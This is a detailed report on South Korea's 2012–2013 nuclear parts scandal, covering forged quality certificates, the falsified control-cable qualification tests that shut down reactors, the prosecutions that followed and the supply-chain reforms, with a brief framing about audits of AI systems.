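# South Korea's forged nuclear parts certificates of 2012–2013 and their lessons for auditing AI systems

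## How reactor parts were certified in South Korea before 2012

In 2012 and 2013 South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged thousands of safety documents for parts in the country's nuclear reactors. In the most serious case, a cable maker, a test laboratory, the state company that designs the reactors and staff of the state company that runs them changed failed safety test results to passes. Governments and companies now want outside bodies to audit and certify AI systems. South Korea already had this kind of arrangement for its reactors, with an outside laboratory, an expert reviewer and a national regulator.

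Nuclear power had long supplied about a third of South Korea's electricity, and by 2013 the country had 23 working reactors. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP) builds, owns and operates all of them. KEPCO E&C, a state-owned engineering company, designs them. Both companies belong to the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the national utility. Since 2011 the regulator has been the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), which relies on the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) for inspection and technical review.

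### What a control cable has to survive

A control cable carries the signals that open a valve or start a pump. *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024), a handbook from King's College London, lists primary pumps, safety valves and ventilation among the equipment these cables control. Normal operation puts little strain on the cables, but in a loss-of-coolant accident a pipe breaks, the water that cools the reactor core escapes as steam, and the building around the reactor fills with heat, pressure, moisture and radiation. Operators then need the valves and pumps that bring in emergency water, and some of the cables to them run through that building. If the insulation cracks, moisture reaches the copper and the signal fails. The steam reaches every cable there at once, so a backup circuit wired with the same product may fail along with the main one.

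An inspector can test some parts on delivery instead of relying on their paperwork. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Managing Counterfeit and Fraudulent Items in the Nuclear Industry* (2019) describes handheld instruments that measure the chromium in a steel pipe within seconds, and a magnet can separate carbon steel from many stainless steels. No comparable test shows how a cable will behave in an accident. A new cable that will crack after thirty years in a warm, radioactive room looks and conducts just like one that will not, so switching it on after installation shows the operator only that it works now.

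The industry tests samples to destruction in advance. Equipment qualification is proof, by test or analysis, that a type of safety equipment will work during an accident even at the end of its service life. To qualify a cable, a laboratory takes samples, checks that they are sound, and then artificially ages them.

Heat stands in for time. The reactions that make plastic brittle run faster when it is hot, and engineers usually estimate how much faster with the Arrhenius equation:

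acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_oven)]

Here E is the activation energy of the ageing reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a cable will spend forty years at 50 °C, the oven runs at 120 °C, and E is 1 electronvolt. The cable then ages about 600 times faster in the oven, so simulating forty years takes about 24 days. If E is 0.8 electronvolts, it takes almost three months. Even a test done honestly therefore depends on judgements that a competent reviewer should check by reading the whole report.

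After heating the samples in an oven, the laboratory exposes them to a radiation dose that represents the years of service plus the accident itself. Next comes the loss-of-coolant test, in which the laboratory puts the samples in a chamber and applies steam at the temperatures and pressures that the plant's designers have calculated for a cooling failure. Finally, it checks that the cable still works and that its insulation holds its voltage. Qualification can also include vibration, flame and earthquake tests, depending on the equipment.

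If a laboratory skips the irradiation, its test shows how a new cable would perform rather than an old one, which is what the test is meant to establish. Radiation breaks and re-links the long molecules in the insulation, which can make a flexible material brittle over time. Fresh insulation may therefore survive steam that would crack irradiated insulation. The difference between irradiated and un-irradiated samples was later one of the main issues in the Korean cable case.

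### Type tests, certificates and commercial-grade parts

Qualification is a type test, in which the laboratory uses up a few samples and the result covers all cable of the same design, provided the factory keeps making it the same way. Each delivered part also comes with its own documents. The IAEA describes certificates that give a part's chemical composition, record that it was heat-treated, or report a measured resistance or operating time. In this report, a quality verification document is any test report or certificate stating that a delivered part meets its specification. A false type test casts doubt on all cable of the tested design in every reactor that has it, not just on one part or batch as a false quality verification document does.

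The industry tends to call fake parts "counterfeit" and parts with false documents "fraudulent." The Korean scandal was mostly fraud in this sense, since the parts generally came from known suppliers but had false documents.

Many of those parts were not built for reactors. A safety-grade part comes from a supplier who manufactures to nuclear requirements and documents the work. A commercial-grade item is an ordinary industrial product, such as a fuse, relay, diode or switch, that a plant accepts for nuclear use after extra checks, known as "dedication". Plants depend on dedication because they outlast their suppliers, who stop making a part or no longer want to do the nuclear testing and paperwork. The buyer, or a third party acting for the buyer, inspects, tests or analyses the item, and may also survey the supplier, watch the work at the factory or look up how the part has performed elsewhere.

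Dedication need not change the part. A dedicated relay can be physically identical to an undedicated one from the same production line, and the plant pays extra for the assurance. A supplier may be tempted to skip the checks and write the certificate anyway, because this costs less and the relay will probably work. The IAEA identifies commercial-grade replacements as one way counterfeit and fraudulent items enter nuclear plants, and limited involvement by engineers in dedication as a common weakness of purchasing programmes.

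### Who checked, and who paid

Accounts of a cable purchase that later went wrong give the best description of the Korean chain of checks. In 2004 KHNP gave a contract for control cable to JS Cable, a Korean manufacturer, on condition that the product met the required standards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, JS Cable then had to get the cable tested, obtain an official test report, and have KEPCO verify the report before it went to KHNP. In a 2020 law-journal article quoted at length in Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020), Philip Andrews-Speed of the National University of Singapore instead names KEPCO E&C as the reviewer, which fits better with that company's work as reactor designer.

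JS Cable chose the laboratory, a private Korean firm called Saehan TEP. KHNP paid for the cable, but JS Cable arranged the testing and presumably paid for it, since that is what outsourcing ordinarily means. The laboratory's client was therefore the one company certain to lose by a failed test, and that client saw the results first. Saehan TEP could have refused to report a pass, but it would have been refusing its own customer.

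According to the IAEA guide, manufacturers typically supply the qualification certificates for their own equipment, and some have falsified them. The risk falls when the plant operator hires the laboratory directly and when laboratories cross-check results. South Korea's regulator began designating the permitted laboratories only after the scandal.

Saehan TEP could not carry out a loss-of-coolant test, so it sent the samples to a laboratory in Canada, a step that KHNP's contract with JS Cable did not make obvious. The people who watched the cable in the steam chamber were three contracts away from KHNP, with the manufacturer, JS Cable, and its chosen laboratory, Saehan TEP, in between. Anyone reviewing the report in Korea would read what those two firms had forwarded.

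KEPCO E&C reviewed the supplier's report next. It had engineers who could spot a bad report and the authority to reject one. But KHNP was the only company building reactors in South Korea, so it was KEPCO E&C's only domestic customer for reactor design. KHNP was also waiting for the cable, so an engineer who rejected a supplier's report created a problem for that customer. Andrews-Speed judges that KHNP had undue influence over KEPCO E&C.

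As the buyer, KHNP made the final decision and could reject the cable or cancel the contract. It also owned the plants, so it had the most to lose from a bad cable in the long run, but in the short run it had reactors to finish. Three of the units that took the cable, Shin-Kori 1 and 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1, were already under construction when the first shipment arrived in February 2008. Rejecting the cable would have meant finding another supplier at KHNP's own expense during construction.

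The regulator could refuse a licence or order a shutdown, but it could not read every certificate. The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013) reported that more than 120,000 test certificates had been filed over the previous decade, which is roughly fifty every working day. KINS could only have examined a sample of the documents, not the parts themselves.

KINS's funding also drew criticism. Green (2019), in *South Korea's corrupt and dangerous nuclear industry*, quotes the same newspaper report as saying that KINS received 60 percent of its annual budget from KHNP. Nuclear opponents used this figure as an argument, and I would not rely too much on it alone. Licence holders' fees also fund other regulators, including most of the budget of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It matters more whether the company that pays can cut the payment when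 it dislikes a finding, which can't be determined from the percentage. Still, every body up to this point in the chain with the power to refuse received money, directly or through one intermediary, from KHNP or from a firm selling to it.

The checks also gave less protection than their number suggests, because only the laboratory staff learned first-hand how the cable would behave in an accident. Everyone else relied on a report. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in conclusions that the IAEA guide adapts, says that each tier of a supply chain relies on the tier before it to verify and document quality, and that documents deserve trust only so far as somebody verifies what they are based on. If a report has been altered, having three more people read it adds very little protection unless one of them asks the laboratory for the original.

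### The industry around the chain

South Korea had one reactor designer and one operator largely because of industrial policy. The IAEA's country profile *Republic of Korea* (2020) dates the decisive step to 1985, when the government adopted a policy of national self-reliance in nuclear power and assigned roles among domestic organisations. Korean firms had until then been subcontractors to foreign ones, but from the third and fourth reactors at Hanbit onwards they were the main contractors, with foreign firms working under them. The policy achieved its aim, but it also gave each job to a single organisation. A reviewer who fell out with the operator therefore had no other operator to work for, and the operator could not get a second opinion at home.

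The 2004 cable order belonged to the same effort. KHNP had previously bought this cable abroad, and JS Cable was the first domestic supplier. According to Andrews-Speed, JS Cable bid without being able to make cable to the specification. It was a new supplier with no record, and KHNP could hardly check the cable on arrival. Both are warning signs in the IAEA's guide to risky purchases. I doubt that inexperience explains much of what followed, because Hobbs and colleagues report inconsistencies in the manufacturing records of roughly 400 parts, going back to 1965, at Creusot Forge, a long-established French maker of heavy reactor components.

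Andrews-Speed puts more weight on how the state ran its companies. KHNP and KEPCO E&C were both monopolies with poor corporate governance and weak internal management. The ministry in charge of energy was directly involved in managing KEPCO and its subsidiaries, and many board members and senior managers were appointed for political reasons. The same ministry was responsible for getting reactors built and keeping them running. Nuclear Monitor, a newsletter that opposes nuclear power, has a motive to favor this diagnosis, but the analysis is by an academic energy specialist and does not depend on a position for or against nuclear power.

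Until a 2014 amendment, the nuclear safety act did not address safety standards for parts and equipment. Selling a substandard component was therefore not illegal in itself, Andrews-Speed writes, and supervision of the supply chain fell to KHNP. Forgery and bribery were illegal, and prosecutors brought such charges in 2013. But a supplier who knew that its part was defective had no duty to tell the regulator. Only the licence holder did, so the NSSC depended on KHNP to learn about defects, and KHNP depended on the supplier.

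Personal ties were common throughout this system. The American Nuclear Society's *South Korea nuclear power* (2014), from a professional body that is not hostile to the industry, describes behind-the-scenes deals, promotion by seniority and connections through families, business and academia as normal practice before the scandal. Critics have since accused the NSSC, too, of revolving-door appointments.

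The press and the public widely call this network the "nuclear mafia" (원전 마피아). In 2013, the prime minister likened the industry to a mafia after weeks of revelations about the links between nuclear companies, their suppliers and the testing firms. It is unclear exactly who belongs to the network. *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by Green, includes KHNP, academia, government and moneyed interests. Andrews-Speed defines its core more narrowly, as the three-way relationship between the government and the two monopolists.

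Kim Min-kyu, who began selling to KHNP for the manufacturer Hyosung Heavy Industries in 2010, told the magazine that executives of supposedly competing suppliers played rock-paper-scissors to decide who would win a contract. The designated losers then submitted dummy bids with doctored papers. Kim said a KHNP purchasing manager once called him, angry that a forgery in one of these bids looked amateurish, and wanted it redone properly.

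## The forged certificates and the failed cable tests, 2003 to 2013

Two separate frauds came to light between November 2012 and May 2013. In the first, suppliers of fuses, switches and other ordinary parts had forged quality certificates on their own. The second, involving control cable, was far more serious because people at several organisations knew the cable had failed its tests and let it be installed in the reactors anyway.

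KHNP had already damaged public trust in February 2012. Its Kori 1 reactor lost all power for almost twelve minutes during a refuelling shutdown, and the plant manager hid the outage from the NSSC for a month. Andrews-Speed, quoted by Nuclear Monitor, writes that the manager justified the silence by citing the risk to public confidence and to the plant's credibility with KHNP's management.

### Certificates without a laboratory

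On 21 September 2012, KHNP received a tip from outside the company about illegal activity among its parts suppliers, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article that Green quotes. Cho and Shim write in *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program* that KHNP began its own investigation that month. By then, suppliers had been submitting false certificates for about nine years, and KHNP's routine checks on incoming parts had not stopped them.

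The Ministry of Knowledge Economy, then in charge of energy, disclosed the forgeries on 5 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. Eight suppliers, reportedly seven Korean and one American, had forged some 60 certificates for 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012, an average of about 130 parts per certificate. Later that month investigators found about 900 more parts, some of them at a sixth reactor, according to Securing Industry's *More falsified spare parts found in South Korean nuclear sector*. The same article values the original 7,682 parts at around $750,000, or roughly $100 each.

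Forging a certificate was also easy. KHNP received certificates from the supplier along with the goods, so a supplier with one genuine certificate on file could change the date or the results and use it again. In *Nuclear Procurement System*, a master's thesis at Seoul National University, Kim (2015) found that most of the false documents from the wider investigation that followed were reused certificates or had altered results. The laboratory named on a certificate did not have to take part and might never find out. KHNP could have caught this kind of forgery by sending the laboratory a copy and asking whether it was genuine.

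Forging the certificates saved the suppliers the cost of the extra checks, and probably time as well. Kim found that only one organisation in the country could carry out the dedication of commercial-grade items, so waits were long. KHNP's bidding also overran by up to five weeks, and KHNP did not extend the delivery deadlines to compensate. Kim's interviews and contract data show that suppliers were under pressure, but not that this pressure led these eight to forge their papers. Industrial Info's *South Korean power shutdowns caused by uncertified nuclear parts* adds that factories in the United States and Europe had reportedly made 95 percent of the parts. Many of the suppliers were therefore probably resellers, and much of what they added to the product was the nuclear paperwork.

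The minister, Hong Suk-woo, said that the parts were "non-core" and could not cause a leak or an accident even if they failed. He may well have been right, since they were fuses, cooling fans and power switches of kinds that other industries also use, and dedication often leaves a part physically unchanged. Kim, who is critical of the whole purchasing system, also reports that the parts turned out not to affect safety. But Kim defines dedication as a process for ordinary parts meant for safety-related uses. If none of these parts had such a use, it is not obvious why KHNP needed the certificates. And once the certificates were known to be false, they were no longer evidence that the parts were sound.

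KHNP shut down Yonggwang 5 and 6, where most of the parts were, to replace them. The other three reactors on the original list, Yonggwang 3 and 4 and Ulchin 3, kept running during the work, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. (KHNP has since renamed the Yonggwang plant Hanbit and the Ulchin plant Hanul.)

### How failed cable tests became passes

Unlike the forged certificates, the cable fraud involved a product that a laboratory had tested, with bad results. Andrews-Speed gives the fullest account of what happened next.

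JS Cable submitted its 2004 bid to KEPCO E&C, which would later have to review the test report. JS Cable presumably knew it could not make cable to the specification, but the contract gave it a large order and a way into the nuclear market. KHNP gained its first domestic supplier of this cable.

A check of the bidder's record and factory should have stopped this purchase. According to a Korea Herald report cited in the American Nuclear Society article, JS Cable twice failed to obtain certification for nuclear parts in 2004, then immediately sold 5.5 billion won (about $5 million) worth of them. This is hard to reconcile with Andrews-Speed's account, in which the testing came after the contract was awarded. The newspaper may have been describing the same two rounds of tests, or earlier failures. If the failures were earlier, KHNP could have known before it signed that the supplier was not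 ready.

Making the contract conditional on the cable meeting the standard was a reasonable way to deal with a new supplier, so long as KHNP was prepared to walk away. It became harder to walk away as the reactors went up. Excavation for Shin-Kori 1 and 2 began in 2005, according to 도 (2014), in *신고리 1, 2호기 재가동의 의의와 경위 및 향후 계획*, an article by the KHNP manager in charge of the two units. (Nuclear Monitor's quotation from Andrews-Speed gives 2017 as the due date for the first delivery, which can't be right, since the cable was already in four reactors by 2013. It is probably a misprint for 2007.)

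Saehan TEP must have known when it took the job from JS Cable that it could not perform the loss-of-coolant test. It presumably earned a fee for work that a Canadian firm, RCM Technologies (RCMT), would do. If KHNP had insisted on approving the laboratory, it could have found this out by asking where the steam chamber was.

RCMT tested six samples, and five failed. Certification had worked up to this point, since a laboratory that did not sell cable had found the product inadequate. Saehan TEP knew the result, and JS Cable apparently did too. JS Cable then sent six more samples. A second round of tests is legitimate if the manufacturer has found and corrected the fault, but Andrews-Speed mentions no such correction.

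Two of the second six passed, but nobody had irradiated those two before the test. The test that KHNP later ran on the replacement cable, which 도 sets out stage by stage, shows how much this matters. The laboratory gave the samples 40 megarads (a unit of absorbed dose) of radiation to represent forty years of normal service, then a much larger dose over 200 hours to represent the accident. A sample that skips irradiation therefore misses the radiation from normal service and most of the radiation that even a new cable would have to survive in the accident.

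It isn't clear who left out the radiation. JS Cable supplied the samples and had the most to gain from a pass, but one of the laboratories could also have made an error. Either way, a reviewer could have caught the omission by asking for each sample's irradiation record. This is a basic request in equipment qualification, and KEPCO E&C had engineers who knew to make it.

RCMT had now tested twelve samples, and three had passed. Two of those three had not been irradiated, so only one pass was valid. The NSSC later also counted nine failures in twelve tests, according to Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013).

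The results then reached KHNP, which could have rejected the cable under its contract. Andrews-Speed writes that KHNP instead told KEPCO E&C to make the test results acceptable. That way KHNP could get its cable without delaying the reactors, and whoever gave the instruction did not have to explain why the first Korean supplier had failed. KHNP was the last company in the chain that could refuse the cable, and only the regulator remained as a check above it.

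KEPCO E&C could still have refused. It had little to gain from the cable itself, but a great deal to gain from good relations with KHNP. Andrews-Speed reports that KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable agreed to modify RCMT's reports so that all the samples appeared to meet the standard. KEPCO E&C's approval was supposed to assure KHNP and the regulator that an independent engineer had read the report and found it sound, but KEPCO E&C had helped to falsify the report at KHNP's request.

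According to 도, Saehan TEP altered graphs that the foreign laboratory had issued. In the later test of the replacement cable, the insulation resistance had to stay at or above one megohm at every stage, including the days in steam. When a pass depends on a threshold like this, someone can turn a failure into a pass by redrawing one curve. The altered report is more convincing than a wholly invented certificate because the laboratory, the samples and most of the data are real.

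RCMT had reported the failures. Its customer was Saehan TEP, so it had no obvious reason to see the version that went to KHNP, and it had no direct line of communication with the Korean regulator. KINS could have caught the fraud by getting the original report directly from RCMT and comparing it with KHNP's version. It would not have needed to repeat the test or know much about cable.

Accounts differ on who was involved. Lee Un-chul, who chaired the NSSC, at first said the forgery was the work of one employee at the Korean laboratory. 도, writing as a KHNP manager, also attributes the forgery to the laboratory and does not mention an instruction from KHNP. Kim writes that the laboratory conspired with both the supplier and the operator.

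The courts have confirmed part of the sequence. KHNP sued JS Cable and others for damages, and Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts* reports on the Supreme Court's ruling. According to Baek, JS Cable colluded with Saehan TEP and other Korean testing firms to falsify test reports, then supplied KHNP with defective cable. Baek dates this to 2013, the year the fraud came out. The ruling supports Andrews-Speed on the supplier and the laboratory, but it doesn't settle what KHNP's staff did, since KHNP was the plaintiff and the dispute was about how much the suppliers owed it. The claim that KHNP gave the instruction therefore depends on Andrews-Speed, though Kim agrees that the operator took part. That claim also fits the incentives better than the story of a single dishonest employee, because a laboratory worker acting alone would have had to get the altered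 graphs past KEPCO E&C's engineers and would have gained much less than the companies did.

### The second tip and the shutdowns

The cable worked under normal operating conditions. Shin-Kori 1 entered commercial operation in February 2011 and Shin-Kori 2 in July 2012, and 도 notes that each ran through its first fuel cycle without stopping. Those runs were not evidence that the cable would survive an accident.

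An anonymous tip started an investigation in April 2013, according to The New York Times. *Korean Industry Perspective on CFSIs* (Chang, 2014), a KINS presentation, refers to "a series of anonymous reports", so there may have been more than one informant. The tip probably came from someone close to one of the companies involved, since few outsiders could have known that the Canadian results differed from the Korean report.

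The investigators then analysed the original test report, which nobody had done before the cable was installed, and confirmed that the cable had failed. The NSSC announced this on 28 May, weeks after the tip. It also judged that the installed cable could not be relied on in an accident, and ordered KHNP to replace it.

The order affected four reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*. Shin-Kori 2 and Shin-Wolsong 1 were running and had to stop immediately. Shin-Kori 1 had been off for maintenance since 8 April and was ready to restart when the order came. Shin-Wolsong 2 was newly built and waiting for approval to begin commercial operation, so the NSSC refused to let it start up.

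At each of the Shin-Kori units, workers had to replace 90 cables totalling about 6 kilometres. These cables controlled 68 valves inside the reactor building or transmitted the valves' positions to the control room. The failed tests do not prove that the cables would have failed in an accident in 2013, because the laboratory had aged its samples to simulate forty years of use and the installed cables were only a few years old. But an accident would have exposed even new cables to the same radiation and steam, and no valid test had shown that they could withstand it.

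The shutdown came just before summer, when South Korea uses a lot of electricity for cooling. The energy ministry had expected 80,000 megawatts of capacity against a peak demand of 79,000. Losing three reactors that would otherwise have been running, at about 1,000 megawatts each, cut the expected capacity to about 77,000. The ministry warned that August would be the worst month and considered rolling blackouts. Kim writes that blackouts did occur and that companies had to close factories. According to a milder account in the Journal of the Electric World, a Korean trade magazine, in its review of the year, the government narrowly got through the summer with appeals to save power, compulsory limits on use and cuts in industrial demand.

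Rejecting the cable before it was installed would have delayed reactors that KHNP was still building. By 2013, the regulator had to take three finished reactors off the grid to reject it, at a time when there was almost no spare capacity.

JS Cable's product was also in Shin-Kori 3 and 4, two larger reactors that were nearly complete. KHNP had the cable tested and reported on 16 October that it had failed both flame and loss-of-coolant tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups*. This was further evidence of a problem with the cable itself and not only its paperwork. The ministry expected the replacement to delay the start of the two reactors by up to a year, and an American company was to supply the new cable.

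For Shin-Kori 1 and 2, KHNP bought replacement cable from another Korean manufacturer. The cable was equivalent in design to one that had passed its tests in 1995, so the rules did not require a new test. KHNP had a loss-of-coolant test done anyway, with inspectors present, and the cable passed. The NSSC had expected the work to take about four months, but it took more than seven. Shin-Kori 1 began generating again on 4 January 2014 and Shin-Kori 2 a week later. Shin-Wolsong 1 returned at around the same time.

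## Investigation, trials and reform, 2013 to 2026

After the cable reports proved false, nobody knew which other certificates in the country's reactors were genuine, and KHNP and the regulator took years to find out.

### Rechecking the documents

KHNP compiled a list of the quality verification documents for its parts. Checkers then visited the organisations that had supposedly issued them and compared KHNP's copies with the originals. If a document was false, KHNP had to replace the part or have it retested. This comparison exposes a reused certificate, which has no matching original, and an altered report like the one for the cable. It can't expose a laboratory that recorded false results, because the original and the copy will match.

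KHNP was investigating its own purchases while some of its own staff were suspects. The regulator assessed samples of KHNP's work, as Weoltae Kim of KINS explained at a 2018 workshop, summarised in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Proceedings of the 2018 Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities/Multinational Design Evaluation Programme* (2019). A second checker can repeat a comparison with an original in minutes, so approving a false document was riskier than under the similar-looking system that had just failed.

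Three different totals are in circulation.

| Count | Documents checked | Falsified | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, October 2013 (World Nuclear News) | 240,000 | 2,287 | not given |
| KINS, earlier count (Green) | not given | 2,114 | 3,408 |
| KINS, later count, Korean documents only | about 290,000 | 2,234 | 1,583 |

The government's figure combines 277 false documents out of 22,000 at 20 older reactors with 2,010 out of 218,000 at eight newer ones, five of which were still under construction. KINS's total of 2,114 consists of 247 documents for replacement parts at all 23 working reactors, 944 for three recently finished units and 923 for the five under construction. KINS listed 62 falsified equipment qualification reports separately, and the government may have included these in its total. That would still leave a gap of about 110, perhaps because KINS moved some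 doubtful documents into the "could not be verified" column. The older reactors apparently had so few documents on the list because checkers looked only at their replacement parts. If so, none of these counts include the papers from their original construction.

Fewer than 1% of the Korean documents were false. The rate was about three times as high among qualification reports (62 of 2,699), each of which certifies every part of the same design. The false reports dated from 1996 to 2012, and 29 of them concerned earthquake resistance.

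Between KINS's two counts, the number of unverifiable documents fell by about 1,800, while the number of known forgeries rose by 120. If both counts cover the same documents, and the new forgeries had previously been listed as unverifiable, then about 7 percent of the unverifiable documents that KINS resolved were forged. At that rate, the remaining 1,583 would include about 100 more forgeries.

KINS counted foreign documents separately and checked them less strictly. Checkers mostly asked the issuing company, by letter or email, to confirm the document. This was probably because the issuers were scattered over many countries, and neither KHNP nor a Korean regulator could make them open their files. An email can still expose an invented certificate, or even an altered one if the issuer compares the attachment with its own copy, but this depends on the issuer making the effort. KINS finished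 assessing the follow-up on Korean documents in September 2015, while the foreign review was still going on in November 2018. This was a sizeable gap, since foreign factories had reportedly made most of the parts in the first fraud.

### The trials

By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of KEPCO. The courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a combined 253 years in prison, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article that Green quotes. The average sentence was a little under four years. Baek reports that Eom, an adviser to JS Cable, received ten years for the cable fraud.

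These totals cover much more than the cable. Kim Jong-shin, a former president of KHNP, was convicted of bribing Park Young-joon, a close aide of President Lee Myung-bak, in return for favourable treatment from the government. Employees of Hyundai Heavy Industries offered bribes to KHNP officials who were buying parts for reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Andrews-Speed, quoted by Nuclear Monitor, writes that investigators looked into 101 companies and found overpayment, favouritism and restricted bidding as well as forgery.

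So not all of the 68 were forgers, and it is unclear how many had anything to do with the cable. Kim Jong-shin's conviction shows that prosecutors were willing to charge KHNP's leaders, but it is not evidence that those leaders ordered anyone to alter a test report.

### What the fraud cost, and who paid

KHNP sued JS Cable, its partners and several individuals for about 400 billion won over the cable in Shin-Kori 3 and 4. Roughly 320 billion won was for construction costs and lost operation while the reactors were delayed. The rest was for retesting the cable and buying and installing a substitute.

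The trial court accepted the claim for direct costs but rejected the claim for delay, because the reactors were still under construction and KHNP had found defects in other parts after the cable work that also held them up. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea* (2026) attributes more than twelve months of delay to the cable, but it also reports that faulty valve parts delayed Shin-Kori 3 again after the recabling was finished in November 2014. KHNP could probably have shown that the cable caused some delay, but it had much more trouble showing that the reactors would otherwise have been ready on time.

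The court recognised a loss of about 100 billion won, but the defendants had to pay only 13.5 billion because the supply contracts limited liability to the total contract amount. KHNP argued that the limit should not protect companies that had broken the law on purpose. The appeal court held that the limit applied regardless of intent, and in September 2020 the Supreme Court let the result stand.

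KHNP was therefore awarded less than a seventh of the loss that the court had recognised. Under such a contract, a supplier that forges a report can lose no more in damages than the price it was going to be paid. If it expects a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the damages cost it on average a fifth of the price, whether the reactor is shut down for a day or a year. Deterrence then has to come from prison, fines and exclusion from later contracts. Even the 13.5 billion may have been hard to collect, since JS Cable was already in liquidation by early 2014.

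A much larger figure, 10 trillion won, often appears as the cost of the whole scandal. Green attributes it to a 2014 parliamentary audit of the losses from suspending reactors, but takes it from a magazine article rather than the audit. The figure comes with no explanation of the method and no breakdown.

Lost electricity sales from the three shut-down reactors come to far less than that sum. Over seven months the reactors would have produced about 16 billion kilowatt-hours. A lawmaker's estimate for four idle reactors, reported by 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 줄줄 새는 '혈세'…원안위·한수원, 국감에서 지적받아*, implies a price of about 79 won per kilowatt-hour, which would make the lost sales worth about 1.3 trillion won. To reach 10 trillion, the audit must have included other losses, such as expensive replacement power or the late start of new reactors. The number may be defensible under some definition of loss,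 but it doesn't measure the same thing as the court's figures.

### The new rules

Revisions to the Nuclear Safety Act placed reporting duties on companies throughout the supply chain, not just on the licence holder. The NSSC also began to inspect suppliers directly. It hired more inspectors, inspected more often and started to examine safety culture, meaning whether staff put safety first and feel able to report problems.

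A designated body now oversees the laboratories that qualify equipment, which should keep this work away from firms like Saehan TEP that cannot run the main test. The laboratories also now send their reports directly to KHNP instead of through the supplier.

Direct delivery to KHNP works well against forgeries like those of 2012, when suppliers acting alone doctored the certificates, but less well against the cable fraud. Saehan TEP took part in that fraud and the genuine results were in Canada, so the rule would have helped only if it had applied to the subcontractor that ran the test. If Andrews-Speed is right that KHNP knew of the failures and asked for acceptable results, KHNP would merely have learned of them sooner from a direct report. Sending a copy to the regulator at the same time would have been a stronger safeguard.

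Parliament dealt with corruption in a separate law, the *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, etc* (2014), which took effect in mid-2015. Article 6 requires KHNP to open its purchasing to competition, keep a record of past purchases and have a procedure for checking whether a certificate is forged.

Articles 14 and 15 target personal ties between buyers and sellers. Executives and designated employees of the state nuclear companies must register their property, and for three years after retirement they may not work for an organisation closely related to their old job. Article 18 forbids suppliers to hire them during that time. The ban gives KHNP buyers less reason to be lenient with a supplier in the hope of a job there. It does not stop a state company from rehiring its own former staff, and a parliamentary audit in 2014 found that KEPCO E&C had rehired some of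 the officials it had dismissed over the scandal.

Under Article 30, forging a performance document now carries up to ten years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won. That maximum prison term is no longer than the sentence Eom had already received without this law. The surcharge in Article 27 is a bigger change. It can reach 500 million won or three times the profit from the offence, whichever is higher. A supplier that made a 10 percent profit on a contract worth 13.5 billion won could face a surcharge of about 4 billion, on top of any damages. This partly fixes the problem of capped liability, though 4 billion is still small beside a loss of 100 billion.

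Article 18 bans forgery by suppliers, but the definition of a supplier excludes state companies. A KEPCO E&C engineer who helped to alter a report would presumably be prosecuted under general criminal law or as an accomplice. Still, it is odd that a law written after the cable fraud applies mainly to private companies, when state company staff also took part in the fraud.

Exclusion from bidding may deter a supplier more than a fine, because KHNP is the only buyer of reactor parts in the country. The government promised to bar forgers for ten years, but in August 2013 The New York Times reported that KHNP was barring them for six months. The 2014 Act allows but does not require the state companies to cancel a supplier's registration or restrict its bidding, and it leaves the details to a decree. KHNP has a reason to be lenient, since each exclusion leaves it with fewer suppliers.

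At the 2018 workshop, Jeongsun Kim, a quality manager at the Korean reactor manufacturer Doosan, said that many competent suppliers were leaving the industry because of recessions and requirements stricter than those elsewhere. Doosan wanted companies to accept one another's audit results so that there would be fewer duplicate audits. This would save money, and most of the audit criteria are the same, but it would also bring back some of the old reliance on other people's checks.

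The Act assigned supervision to the companies' own auditors and the energy ministry. Under Article 19, each state company's auditor checks whether staff and suppliers obey the rules, then publishes the results. The ministry inspects the companies, reports to the National Assembly every year and can seek the dismissal of executives who ignore its orders. It must also tell the NSSC at once about anything that affects safety. This gave serious powers to a ministry that also wanted reactors built. Article 23 allows a single government council to discuss both supervising the industry and promoting reactor exports.

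### Whether the rules worked

In June 2014, before the 2014 Act had passed, the energy ministry announced that 24 companies had submitted 39 fabricated quality certificates for replacement parts. The ministry found the forgeries during a two-month audit of six state testing facilities, which had missed them because they skipped a required second test. This was progress in one respect, since the audit had not depended on a tip, but state ownership evidently did not prevent careless testing.

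In a similar recent case outside the nuclear industry, the state-owned Korea Electrical Safety Corporation found 979 false or improper inspections by its own staff over five years, according to 서울신문's *[단독] "안전보다 실적?"…한국전기안전공사 '허위점검' 5년간 1000건 육박* (2026). Inspectors had skipped mandatory checks or passed equipment despite signs of trouble. Critics blame the corporation's sideline of selling safety diagnoses to the businesses it oversees.

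Informants had exposed both of the original frauds, so the industry's treatment of the next informant matters. In May 2014 Kim Min-kyu, the Hyosung sales manager who described the rock-paper-scissors bidding, oversaw a delivery to the Hanul plant of 11 transformers, which manage the flow of power to emergency equipment. He discovered that their safety licences had not been renewed. Kim reported the corruption through Hyosung's internal channel in 2015, and Hyosung fired him. He then went to the competition regulator, which referred the case to prosecutors, and in 2018 he went to the press. A few months later, three years after his internal report, prosecutors charged six employees of Hyosung and its co-conspirator LS Industrial Systems with collusion.

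The NSSC now pays people who report violations. In 2019 it awarded 14 whistleblowers a total of 48.15 million won, according to Nuclear Monitor. The average award was about 3.4 million won (roughly $3,000), which is unlikely to persuade someone in Kim's position to risk a career.

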